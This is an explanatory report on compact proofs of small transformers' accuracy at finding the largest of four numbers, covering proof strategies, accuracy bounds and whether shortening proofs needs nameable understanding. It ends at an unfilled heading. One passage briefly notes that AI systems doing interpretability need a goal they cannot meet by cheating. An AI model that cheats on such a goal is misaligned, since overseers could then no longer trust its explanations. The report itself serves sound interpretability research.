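# Whether shortening proofs about neural networks requires understanding that humans can put into words

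## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on examples and repeatedly shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network may answer almost every question correctly, but nobody chose its weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them why its answers are right. Engineers therefore judge networks mostly by testing them on a sample of inputs. A proof, by contrast, guarantees something about every input in a stated range.

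For a finite range of inputs, one such proof can always be produced in principle by running the network on every input, counting the correct answers and keeping the record. This takes too much computation for all but the smallest networks. A *compact proof* is a proof about a specific trained network that takes much less computation to check than running the network on every input. Writing one requires using something about how the network works, and the open question is whether a person must be able to put it into words. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach with small networks that pick out the largest of four numbers. The examples below come from those networks.

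### A small network and its matrices

Language models and toy versions of them work on tokens, which are items from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In a chatbot, a token is a word or a piece of one. In the toy network, it is a whole number from 0 to 63, and an input is a sequence of four tokens. The network looks up each token in a table of weights to get a vector, here a list of 32 numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. At the end, another table converts the vector at the last position into 64 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the token with the highest logit, so it is right exactly when the correct token's logit is higher than the other 63.

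One attention head, the component that moves information from one position to another, sits between the two tables. For the last position, the head computes a score for each of the four positions and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. It then transforms each position's vector and adds the results, weighted by the shares. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a head's weights can be separated into those that determine which tokens the information comes from and those that determine how a chosen token affects the output. The last token's own vector also reaches the output table by a direct path that bypasses the head. The logits are the sum of the contributions from the head and the direct path, so one can study each separately. Unlike the toy network, ordinary language models stack dozens of layers and alternate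 attention heads with blocks of nonlinear units.

Every table of weights is a matrix, and the rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows in it. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of a single row, so a 64-by-64 matrix of rank one has 4,096 entries but can be written down with 128 numbers: 64 for the shared row and 64 for the multiples. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices and gives each a size, called its singular value, with the largest first. When the first singular value is much larger than the rest, the first rank-one matrix closely approximates the whole matrix and takes far fewer numbers to write down.

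Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights, how it computes its outputs. Elhage and colleagues compared it to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. The result is called a mechanistic explanation, and the field has had trouble telling good ones from bad ones. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point to explanations that looked plausible but turned out to be incomplete or to match nothing inside the network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative and notes that its researchers share no formal definition of a mechanistic description.

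Proofs entered the field partly as a remedy for this. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross, who led the 2024 work, told Daniel Filan that the project began as an effort to prove things about networks and became a way of grading explanations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) states the idea most briefly. Someone who understands a network well should be able to write a proof that it performs well, and the better the understanding, the shorter the proof. This thesis needs both evidence and a definition of proof.

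### A bound and the program that computes it

Write M for the network, t for an input, l for the correct answer and f for a scoring rule. The theorems all have the form

s̄ = E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

where E stands for the average over a stated distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues give a correct answer the score 1 and a wrong one the score 0, and they count all sequences equally. The average s̄ is then simply the network's accuracy over all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences, and b is the accuracy bound, the share of inputs that the proof guarantees the network answers correctly.

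Even a high bound of this sort allows a rare, disastrous answer. The template allows other scoring rules and weightings of the inputs. Gross told Filan that switching to them is easy but that the bounds may be much worse.

The proof uses a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. A general argument, Q, establishes that this number never exceeds the network's average performance: for *every* network M′ of the given design, C(M′) ≤ E[ f(l, M′(t)) ]. Running C on the actual network M gives the number b. The complete proof consists of Q and the trace of that run, which records every step C carried out on M's weights.

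Because Q applies to every network, it contains no claim about how the network at hand works. Whatever its author knows about the mechanism goes into the design of C, so a mistaken explanation weakens the bound but never makes it false. For instance, C might skip most of the calculation for a matrix that looks nearly rank one and allow for the largest error this could cause. If the matrix is in fact nothing like rank one, C returns a low number that is still a valid bound.

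Q may take a few pages, but its author writes it only once, and the weights of any serious network fill far more space. Gross and colleagues therefore take the length of the trace as the length of the proof. They measure it in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and by how fast it grows with vocabulary size, sequence length and network width. This measure makes sense only if the proof is in a formal system where checking time grows linearly with proof length. Standard set theory meets this condition, but some systems that programmers favour, such as Martin-Löf type theory, do not, because a short expression can set off a very long computation in the checker. For those systems, one counts the checker's steps instead.

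Q is about exact real numbers, but computers round, so a fully rigorous proof would also need bounds on the rounding error in C and in the network itself. Gross and colleagues left both bounds to future work and expect existing methods to be enough.

### The line a proof has to beat

The brute-force proof uses the network itself as C and runs it on every possible input. Its bound is exact, b = s̄, and it is the longest of the available proofs. The run takes a minute or two for sequences of four numbers, but each additional number makes the set of possible inputs 64 times larger. For sequences of twenty, the run would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3.

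The empty proof is at the other extreme. Accuracy is at least 0% by definition, so C can return 0 without reading any of the weights. The proof has almost no length, but its bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing.

A straight line joins the two. A proof that runs the network on half of the sequences and counts the rest as failures can guarantee an accuracy of up to 50%. Because the proof's author may pick sequences that the network is known to get right, the bound rises in proportion to the work until it reaches the true accuracy, then stays flat. Gross described this line to Filan as the baseline for a proof that contains no understanding. Knowledge of the mechanism puts a proof above the line, with a better bound for the same work or the same bound for less work.

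Testing a network on a thousand randomly chosen inputs takes little computation and gives a good estimate of its accuracy, but the estimate holds only with high probability, and the sample can miss a rare kind of input on which the network always fails. Gross's further reason for wanting proofs was that if people are going to have powerful AI systems interpret networks, those systems need a goal they cannot meet by cheating, and a short proof with a tight bound is hard to fake.

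To get above the line, the author sorts inputs into groups and has C handle each group all at once. This is difficult because the members of a group differ, and C must not process each one separately. Interpretability researchers have a standard test for whether the parts of a network they have not explained matter, which is to overwrite those parts with zeros, averages or values from some other input and see whether the network still performs. A proof needs a harsher test, which sets the unexplained parts to whatever values hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, and this report calls it *worst-case replacement*.

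Suppose that, for some group of inputs, the explained part of a network puts the correct logit 10 points above the next highest, and the unexplained part can move any logit up or down by at most 3. In the worst case, the correct logit loses 3 and the other gains 3, which leaves a lead of 4. C can therefore conclude that the network is right on the whole group without running it on any of the inputs. If the unexplained part could move logits by up to 6, the correct logit would fall 2 points behind in the worst case, and C would have to count every input in the group as a failure, even if the network in fact gets them all right.

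There can be too many combinations of worst values to try. The general remedy is a relaxation, which replaces the real inputs with a set of simplified ones. The simplified inputs need not be possible inputs, but each real input must have a simplified counterpart whose score is no higher. If Q also proves that a few extreme cases are the worst of the simplified inputs, C only needs to evaluate those cases.

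Compressing a proof trades off against faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network actually computes. A shorter proof leaves out more of the calculation and has to assume the worst-case value for everything it omits, so the bound drops unless the omitted part is negligible. Gross and colleagues measure this loss by the ratio b/s̄, which is 1 for a perfectly tight bound. A low ratio can mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but nobody has found a short way to prove how small the omitted part is.

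### What proof length does not count

"Short" here means quick to check. Researchers may spend months studying a network to find a proof, or train a second network to help them, and none of this adds to the proof's length. Gross and colleagues apply the rule even to singular value decomposition. They count only the computation C needs to verify a decomposition somebody has already found, by confirming that the pieces have the required form and multiply back to the original matrix.

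A person can run a proof checker and learn that a bound holds without understanding the proof. Filan raised a related worry with Gross, that a machine might one day produce a compact proof that doesn't enlighten its reader. Gross agreed that reading such a proof may not be enough, but thought it would still establish that an explanation exists, leaving a "translation problem" between the language of mathematics and the language of the brain. He was optimistic that a compact enough proof could be translated, though he presented this only as a hope. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a reason for caution in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that understanding and compression are closely related, but that it is far from obvious that anyone understands a zip file better than the document it compresses.

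It also matters what the proof compresses. "It computes max" completely describes the behaviour of a network that always finds the largest number, but it doesn't shorten the proof, because the proof has to show that these particular weights compute the maximum. As Gross told Filan, the phrase describes what the network does, not how it does it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a similar distinction between an explanation that merely produces the same outputs as the network and one whose intermediate steps match the network's.

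A compact proof compresses the record of the network's computation over all inputs, not the network itself. The size of one doesn't determine the size of the other. A loop is a very short program, but the record of running it a billion times is enormous. Rewriting a network with far more units, only a handful of which are active on any given input, lengthens its description but may reduce the work per input and so shorten the record.

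### Two senses of insight

What must someone know to write C? Gross told Filan that, after long, close study of a network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock), its symmetry seemed to come down to two building blocks. Some details make no difference to the network's behavior, and the network handles some cases the same way. This is *structural insight*, or knowledge of which inputs or parts a network treats alike or ignores, stated without saying what they mean. *Nameable insight* is knowledge that a person can state in concepts, grasp, and use in new cases.

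In one of Gross's examples, a language model treats two capitalisations of the same word almost identically in nearly all contexts, so a proof could merge inputs that differ only in this respect. The structural version of this insight might be that replacing token 4,017 with token 9,220 changes no logit by more than some small amount. The nameable version is that the two tokens are the same word with and without a capital letter. Anyone who has the nameable version can guess that other pairs differing only in capitalisation will behave the same way, whereas the structural version covers one pair of tokens and doesn't explain why they behave alike.

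The name is easy to supply in this example, but it may not always be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that play a part in a network's computation but that humans could not translate into their own terms with any amount of effort. They conjecture that there are few or no important alien concepts. They call this a precondition for the success of interpretability, but offer no argument that it is true.

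Gross told Filan that finding proofs of reasonable size is in some sense "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can find such a proof without the understanding. If shortening a proof requires understanding that people can put into words, a machine that produced short proofs would also have to produce explanations that people can follow. If structural insight is enough, the machine could produce a short, correct and fully checked proof about a network that remained as opaque to everyone as before.

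## How was the proof about one small transformer shortened?

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the largest of four numbers. They then looked for compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. They shortened the proofs in stages, each time using a particular fact about how the networks work to reduce the computation required.

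The researchers chose an easy task because few large software systems have ever had a full correctness proof, and they wanted the simplest setting in which to test whether anyone can reason about a network with less computation than brute force. They used sequences of four numbers because the brute-force proof was not feasible for longer ones, and that proof gave them an exact accuracy to compare the shorter proofs with. The networks share a single-head design and differ only in their random seeds. Training each one took less than an hour of processor time and used 384,000 random sequences, under 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. On average, the trained networks answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly, so most of what a proof has to establish is about sequences not used in training.

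### How the networks find the largest number

Three tables, each with 64 rows and 64 columns, nearly determine a network's output. Each table is a product of several weight matrices.

- The attention-score table, S, has a row for each possible last token and a column for each token that the head might attend to.
- The copying table, V, has a row for each attended token and a column for each possible answer. An entry is the amount that full attention to the token would add to the answer's logit.
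- The direct table, D, gives the amount that the last token adds to each answer's logit by the path that bypasses the head.

The paper names them EQKE, EVOU and EU, after the matrices that go into them. For a sequence t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, the logit of an answer a is, apart from small effects of position,

logit(a) = p₁V(t₁, a) + p₂V(t₂, a) + p₃V(t₃, a) + p₄V(t₄, a) + D(t₄, a)

where pᵢ is the share of attention that goes to tᵢ. To get the shares, the head looks up the four scores in the last token's row of S and divides them by √32. It then raises e to the power of each result and divides each of the four numbers by their sum. This function is the softmax.

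Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism by inspecting one network and then confirmed it with measurements on all 151. In the attention-score table, the rows are nearly identical, and the scores within each row rise with the size of the attended token. The table is therefore close to rank one, with a first singular value of about 7800 and a second of about 13. In the rank-one matrix for the first singular value, the vector for the last token is almost constant, and the vector for the attended token rises steadily from token 0 to token 63. The head therefore attends more to larger tokens, almost regardless of the last token.

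Attention rises steeply with the size of the token. When a token is larger by one, its scaled score is 1.236 higher on average, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4. At that rate, the 50 in the sequence 12, 49, 50, 7 gets 77% of the attention, and the 49 gets nearly all the rest. In the sequence 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50's share falls to 53%. Sequences with other tokens just below the largest are the hard cases for both the networks and the proofs.

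In the copying table, the largest entry in almost every row lies on the diagonal, so attending to a 50 raises the logit of 50 more than any other. The off-diagonal entries are about 22 points lower than the diagonal ones on average. The pattern fails for tokens up to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. The entries of the direct table are only about 2.5 points in size. In the inspected network, they mostly favour larger answers regardless of the last token, which is sensible because large numbers are more often the maximum.

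Position hardly matters, although the networks add a different vector at each position. The researchers folded the average of these vectors into the three tables and put the deviations from it into two small separate tables. When they set the positional part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

So the networks attend mostly to the largest token and copy it. But this account is based on averages and one deletion test, while a proof has to allow for the worst-case effect of every part the account neglects.

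### Starting from brute force

The brute-force proof doesn't use the tables. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion, to cover all 64⁴ sequences, and its bound averages 99.92%.

Gross told Filan that he looked for shorter proofs by setting the length first. He might decide, for instance, that the work could grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size, which allows a separate case for every combination of three tokens. He then went through the parts of the network, asking how to capture as much of the variation as possible within that number of cases. One of the three tokens in each case always had to be the maximum, because the network receives its tokens as 64 unrelated symbols and a proof can't assume in advance that the network treats a maximum of 50 like a maximum of 51.

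### Three distinct tokens are enough

The cubic proof checks what the paper calls pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the last token, and one other token that is smaller than the maximum and may occur more than once. Gross and colleagues proved that checking these is enough, because the network is right on a given sequence if it is right on every pure sequence that has the same maximum and last token and uses only tokens from the given sequence.

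The proof is a form of convexity argument. The head's output is a weighted average, and a weighted average is never larger than its largest term. On its own, this fact gives an accuracy bound of 0%, because it allows for a head that ignores the maximum altogether, and such a network would always be wrong. A useful argument must also account for how much attention each token gets, because a token that would badly harm the output if the head attended to it may get so little attention that a milder token does more harm.

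An illustration with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Take the sequence 48, 49, 50, 50 and ask whether the wrong answer 49 could beat the right answer 50. Suppose that full attention to a 50 would put the wrong answer 20 points behind, that full attention to the 49 would put it 30 points ahead, and that full attention to the 48 would put it 10 points ahead. Suppose also that the attention weights, before the head divides by their sum, are 12 for each 50, 4 for a 49 and 1 for a 48. The wrong answer's lead is then

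(1 × 10 + 4 × 30 + 24 × (−20)) / (1 + 4 + 24) = −350/29 ≈ −12.1

so the network correctly prefers 50. There are two ways to make the sequence pure:

- 49, 49, 50, 50 gives (8 × 30 − 480) / (8 + 24) = −240/32 = −7.5
- 48, 48, 50, 50 gives (2 × 10 − 480) / (2 + 24) = −460/26 ≈ −17.7

The fraction for the mixed sequence falls between those for the two pure ones. Its numerator, −350, is halfway between −240 and −460, and its denominator, 29, is halfway between 32 and 26. A fraction built this way always lies between the other two if the denominators are positive, and attention weights always are. So if the wrong answer loses on both pure sequences, it must also lose on the mixed one. The direct table adds the same amount in all three cases, so it doesn't affect the argument. When a sequence contains three different smaller tokens, one can repeat the replacement until only one kind is left.

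The order of the tokens still has a slight effect, which a proof must account for. The researchers showed that, in the worst orders, all copies of the third token sit together in the positions that attract the most attention or in those that attract the least. The program therefore tries both arrangements and keeps the worse result. Position also has a small effect on copying, and for this the program assumes that the most harmful position gets all the attention.

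The program shortens the proof by checking tokens individually instead of running the network on every sequence. For each choice of maximum, last token and number of other tokens below the maximum, it tests each value those other tokens could take and lists the ones on which the network is certain to be right. The network is then correct on any sequence whose other tokens all come from this list. Suppose the maximum is 50, the last token is 20, and two of the three remaining tokens are smaller than 50. If 45 of the 50 candidates pass, then 50 tests show that the network is correct on 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences, where the factor of 3 counts the positions the 50 can take. Across all combinations, about 179,000 tests replace 16.8 million runs of the network. Each test is also quick, because the program computes the tables once and then only looks up entries.

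The whole proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, four million times fewer than brute force. Its bound averages 95.3%, while a brute-force proof that stopped after the same number of operations could guarantee only about 0.00002%.

The missing 4.6 percentage points come from worst-case assumptions. One failed test also excludes many sequences at once. If the network fails when three 49s occur with a single 50, the program cannot count as correct any sequence that has its only 50 in the last place and a 49 anywhere else, even though the network gets many of these right.

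Gross told Filan that getting this far required only the insight that the network gets the right answer by paying attention to a single token, with everything else treated as error. That token is the largest, but the argument doesn't depend on this. The maximum appears in the grouping of cases because it is the correct answer, which any proof of accuracy has to refer to. According to the paper, the convexity theorems apply more generally to tasks in which a network must retrieve one element of its input.

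### Getting below the cube of the vocabulary

A cubic proof takes little compute with 64 tokens, but the 50,000 or so tokens of a language model would form more than 10¹⁴ combinations of three. The cubic proof tests every possible third token for each maximum and last token, and it adds up table entries that together depend on three tokens. A sub-cubic proof can do neither, because it may go through pairs of tokens but not triples.

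#### Grouping the small tokens

The program treats all sufficiently small third tokens as a group instead of testing them one at a time. The steep attention scores help here because they give tokens well below the maximum very little attention. In the network that Gross and colleagues inspected, full attention to the maximum usually puts the correct answer at least 7 points ahead, but full attention to some other token can favour a wrong answer by about 43 points. A token one below the maximum gets about a third as much attention as the maximum, which reduces the 43 points to about 13, still enough to overturn the lead. The harm falls to about 1.1 points for a token three below the maximum and about 0.3 for a token four below, so at that distance it makes little difference which small token it is.

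The program replaces the whole group with one imaginary token. This token has the most harmful copying effect in the group and the attention score that draws the most attention away from the maximum, though these may come from different real tokens. If the network would still give the correct answer with the imaginary token, it also does so with every token in the group.

A token counts as small if it is below the maximum by at least a set gap. The program reads the gaps from a table prepared beforehand and only verifies that they work. Most are between 1 and 5. The simplest way of finding them takes longer than the brute-force proof, but the search doesn't count towards the length of the proof. The program doesn't count a sequence as proven correct if any token is smaller than the maximum but inside the gap. In the inspected network, this excludes about 6.9% of all sequences before any other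 losses. The researchers sketched a way to recover some of them but didn't implement it.

#### Adding up the paths separately

The correct answer's lead over a wrong answer is the sum of two parts. The part from the head depends mainly on the maximum and the wrong answer, and the part from the direct path depends on the last token and the wrong answer. Computing this sum for every combination would again mean going through every triple of maximum, last token and wrong answer. It is faster to find the lowest value of each part separately and add the two. The result is a valid lower bound on the lead, but it is often far too low because the two lowest values may belong to different wrong answers.

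The "mean+diff" trick avoids most of this loss. The invented numbers below are the points by which each part puts the correct answer ahead of two wrong answers, A and B. The example has only two possible last tokens and two possible maximums.

| Part of the lead | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, last token 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Direct path, last token 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Head, maximum 1 | −4 | 5 |
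| Head, maximum 2 | −3 | 6 |

The smallest total lead is 5, against B, so the network is right in every case. The shortcut adds the lowest direct value, 0, to the lowest head value, −4, for a total of −4. The network would then count as wrong, although no actual combination gives a lead below 5.

With mean+diff, the program first averages the direct path over the last tokens, which gives 11 against A and 0 against B. It adds these averages to the head's values for the same wrong answer. The lowest sum is now 5 (0 + 5, against B). Then it subtracts the largest amount by which any direct value falls below its average, which is 1, since 10 is one less than 11. The resulting bound is 4. That is one point below the truth, but still positive. In general, with f̄ for the average of f over x,

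min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f̄(y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − f̄(y)]

Each minimum on the right involves only two variables. If each variable takes 64 values, there are about 8,000 combinations to check instead of 262,144.

The inequality holds for any numbers, but it gives a good bound only when f changes little with x, which in the example means that the last token makes little difference. The researchers knew this was true of their networks and used the mean+diff trick to combine the attention calculation with the other tables. Their plain sub-cubic proof gives a bound of 70.2% in about 2²¹ operations, compared with 34.9% for the same number of operations without mean+diff.

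#### Replacing tables with simpler ones

The remaining proofs save work on the tables themselves. Multiplying out the full attention-score table is one of the larger computations in a sub-cubic proof. Since the table is nearly rank one, the program can compute the rank-one part exactly and bound the remainder. Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the shares of attention, so the program only has to bound the difference between two entries in the same row of the remainder.

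By a standard result, this difference is at most √2 times the remainder's largest singular value. The researchers usually got a tighter limit with the "max row-diff" trick. Suppose the remainder is a product of two matrices, A and B. For each row of B, the program computes the spread, which is the largest entry minus the smallest. Then, for each row of A, it multiplies the absolute value of each entry by the spread of the matching row of B and adds up the results. The sum is at least as large as the difference between any two entries in that row of the product. For example, suppose a row of A is (2, −1) and the rows of B are (5, 3, 4) and (1, 1, 2). The spreads are 2 and 1, so the limit is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The row of the product is (9, 5, 6), whose largest difference is 4. The program computes each spread only once, however many rows A has, and never has to multiply A by B.

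The same methods work for the direct table. Ten ways of handling the remainder of the attention scores, five ways of handling the direct table, and the choice of whether to use mean+diff give 100 sub-cubic strategies. The brute-force and cubic proofs bring the total to 102. Gross and colleagues ran them on all 151 networks. In the table of results, v is the vocabulary size, k the sequence length and d the width of the network. The operation counts are rounded to the nearest power of two, and the bounds are averages over the networks.

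| Proof | Growth of the work | Operations | Accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention scores | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank attention scores, singular values only | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Low-rank direct table | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
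| Low-rank direct table, singular values only | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |
| Both tables low-rank | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Attention scores handled factor by factor | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| The same, with a low-rank direct table | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

These values are from the paper's final version of December 2024. Gross and colleagues first posted the paper in June 2024 and revised it many times. Bounds quoted from early versions can be noticeably higher.

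The bounds depend heavily on how a proof handles the parts it neglects. Replacing the attention-score table with a low-rank version lowers the bound by less than 3 points when the program uses the row-diff trick, and by about 42 points when it relies on singular values alone. Relying on singular values alone for the direct table lowers the bound to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably among the 64 sequences of one number repeated four times, which the program checks separately. The copying table is reliable for about 57 tokens, which matches that count. In the last two proofs, the program bounds the remainder of the attention scores without multiplying any two of its factors together, and the estimated errors compound.

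The table also shows that on networks of this size, the low-rank proofs take 2²¹ or 2²² operations, the same as the plain sub-cubic proof or slightly more. Their work would grow more slowly with a larger vocabulary and a wider network, but this advantage is incomplete because the term v²d remains in every sub-cubic row. The researchers found no efficient way to avoid multiplying out the copying table. The large savings demonstrated so far come from two other steps. Going from brute force to the cubic proof cut the number of operations by a factor of four million and lowered the bound by less than 5 points. Going from the cubic proof to the plain sub-cubic proof cut it by a factor of about sixteen and lowered the bound by 25 points.

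### Longer sequences

To find out whether the strategies also work on larger input spaces, Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on sequences of five, ten and twenty numbers, including one group with a vocabulary of 128. Brute force was infeasible for all of these, so they estimated the true accuracy by sampling.

| Numbers in sequence | Vocabulary | True accuracy | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
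|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 64 | 99.90% | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 99.88% | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 99.72% | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% | 62.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 99.5% | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

Going from four numbers to twenty multiplies the work of the cubic proof by about sixteen and the work of brute force by 2¹⁰¹. On networks that take sequences of twenty, the cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy, while nobody could ever complete the brute-force proof. The researchers didn't need a new insight, because a sequence of twenty numbers still has one maximum and one last token, and the convexity argument still reduces all the others to a single third token.

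The bounds get looser as the sequences get longer, probably in part because of how the program counts. Suppose 49 out of 50 candidates for the third token pass the test. If a sequence has two other tokens, the one failure excludes about 4% of the sequences in that group. If it has eighteen, the failure excludes about 30%, because a longer sequence is more likely to contain the bad token.

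## Does that experiment show that shorter proofs need more understanding?

Gross and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2024 paper that shorter proofs "seem to require and provide more mechanistic understanding", and they called their evidence preliminary in the conclusion. Gross made a stronger claim in a 2025 interview with Filan, where he called the search for proofs of reasonable size "understanding-complete". The earlier claim describes the proofs people have found so far, but the later one also rules out short proofs that don't require understanding, even of kinds nobody has looked for.

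The claim that short proofs require understanding is also separate from the claim that they provide it. The first means that nobody can write a short proof without knowing how the network works, and the second means that a person can learn how the network works by reading one. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim.

### Counting what an explanation leaves open

To look for a link between understanding and proof length, the researchers needed to measure how much understanding a proof uses. Lawrence Chan, one of the authors, devised a measure called the *unexplained dimensionality* to make the paper's takeaway clearer. It is the number of free values that the explanation does not fix, which the proof must still read off the network by enumeration. A lower number is supposed to mean more understanding.

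The calculation separates the parts of a proof that use some known structure, such as an attention-score table that is close to rank one, from the parts that the proof treats as black boxes. A black box is a function the proof assumes nothing about, so the program has to evaluate it on every possible input. Each black box counts for the number of values needed to write it out as a lookup table. For example, a function that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers counts for 128. The unexplained dimensionality of the proof is the sum of these counts.

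In the brute-force proof, the whole network is one black box. It returns 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ inputs, so the count is

64⁴ × 64 = 64⁵ = 2³⁰

or about a billion. In the cubic proof, the black boxes are the attention-score table, the copying table and the direct table, with 64 × 64 entries each, and the two small tables for the effects of position, with 64 × 4 entries each. That makes

3 × 4,096 + 2 × 256 = 12,800

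which is about 2¹⁴, the rounded figure in the paper. For sequences of twenty numbers, the brute-force count rises to 2¹²⁶, while the cubic count only grows to 14,848 because the three large tables stay the same size.

The fall from a billion to 12,800 comes from knowing the network's architecture, which was known before training, and not from understanding what training did to the weights. Splitting the network into tables is algebra that works for any network of this design, including an untrained one. The network's 8,320 weights determine all billion logits exactly, so anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can describe the network's behaviour completely with fewer numbers than the 12,800 that the cubic proof leaves "unexplained".

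### Does length follow the count?

When Gross and colleagues plotted the operations each proof takes against its unexplained dimensionality, they saw what they called a "suggestive correlation". They gave no coefficient. The rounded averages for the main strategies are these:

| Proof | Unexplained values | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2³⁰ | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 2¹⁴ | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |
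| Low-rank attention scores | 2¹² | 2²² |
| Low-rank direct table | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |
| Both tables low-rank | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |
| Attention scores handled factor by factor | 2¹² | 2²¹ |

The brute-force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs come in the same order whether ranked by operations or by unexplained values, and the gaps between them are wide enough to produce a correlation on their own. Within the sub-cubic group, which contains 100 of the 102 strategies, the two measures don't always give the same order. The proof with low-rank attention scores leaves about half as many values unexplained as the plain sub-cubic proof, but takes about twice as many operations. Simplifying the direct table as well should lower the number of unexplained values further, but the rounded figure goes up.

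Rounding to powers of two may exaggerate both anomalies, and they disappear in the networks with a vocabulary of 128, where the low-rank proof takes the same rounded number of operations as the plain one and simplifying the second table no longer raises the count. So the correlation may be cleaner in larger networks, but in the networks the researchers studied most closely, it depends on three clusters of points.

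Some correlation between proof length and unexplained dimensionality was also inevitable. A proof needs at least one operation for every network value it enumerates, so a proof with 2²¹ operations can't enumerate 2³⁰ values. Short proofs must therefore have low counts, however much their authors understand. Even an empty proof, which enumerates nothing, would show the most understanding by this measure because its unexplained dimensionality is zero, so the count is informative only alongside the accuracy bound.

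Unexplained dimensionality measures structural insight at most, not whether anyone understands the concepts involved. Treating the attention-score table as rank one reduces the count by the same amount whether or not anyone has noticed that its one direction tracks the size of the token. Gross and colleagues made a similar point in a footnote. They were tempted to analyse that direction further, since the scores rise almost linearly along it, but the proof did not yet need this fact. They concluded that an automated search for compact proofs should not be expected to find it.

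### The same proof on 151 networks

There is better evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound, because it comes from running the same program on many networks. The explanation treats the attention-score table as rank one, which is closer to the truth for some of the 151 networks than for others. The ratio of the table's first singular value to its second measures how close the table is to rank one. This ratio averages about 620, with a standard deviation of 130.

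The researchers plotted this ratio against b/s̄, the accuracy bound as a share of the true accuracy. The trend was clearest for the strategy that bounds the neglected part of the table using only its singular values. For that strategy, the fitted line rises by about 2.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of the ratio, and the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in b/s̄ between networks (R² = 0.41). In the networks with longer sequences, R² for the same strategy ranges from 0.22 to 0.42.

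A trend was to be expected, because this strategy allows for an error proportional to the largest singular value of whatever the rank-one table leaves out, so a network with a smaller remainder incurs a smaller penalty. The result is still useful. Since the program and its length are fixed, differences in the bound come from the networks and not from the ingenuity of the proof's author, as they should if the bound is to be used to grade an explanation. But the networks differ here in how well they fit a structure, and a computer can calculate the ratio for all 151 of them without anyone knowing what the first direction stands for.

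### Why more understanding goes with looser bounds

Across all the strategies together, however, proofs that use more knowledge of the mechanism seem to have looser bounds. The brute-force proof uses none and has the tightest bound, the cubic proof uses a little and has the second tightest, and the sub-cubic proofs use the whole explanation and have the loosest.

Gross and colleagues recognised this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group of data reverses when the groups are pooled. Among proofs of similar length, those that use more knowledge have tighter bounds. For example, the mean+diff trick works because the last token makes little difference, and it doubles the bound of the plain sub-cubic proof without making the proof noticeably longer. But the proofs that use the most knowledge are also the shortest, and short proofs have looser bounds.

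Their explanation is that using more understanding means compressing more, which loosens the bound no matter how good the understanding is, unless the network can be compressed without loss. A short proof should therefore be compared with an equally short proof that doesn't use the understanding, and that proof would guarantee almost nothing. This explanation fits the data well.

The researchers also argue the converse, that loose bounds point to gaps in understanding, and they expect the bounds to improve as interpretability matures. If both arguments are accepted, it is hard to see which result could count against the thesis. A tight bound would show good understanding, and a loose one would show either that the understanding is incomplete or that the network doesn't compress well. This is acceptable if compact proofs are a metric for the quality of understanding, as the researchers describe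 them, but it is a weakness if the thesis is supposed to be a finding.

### Could a short proof do without the explanation?

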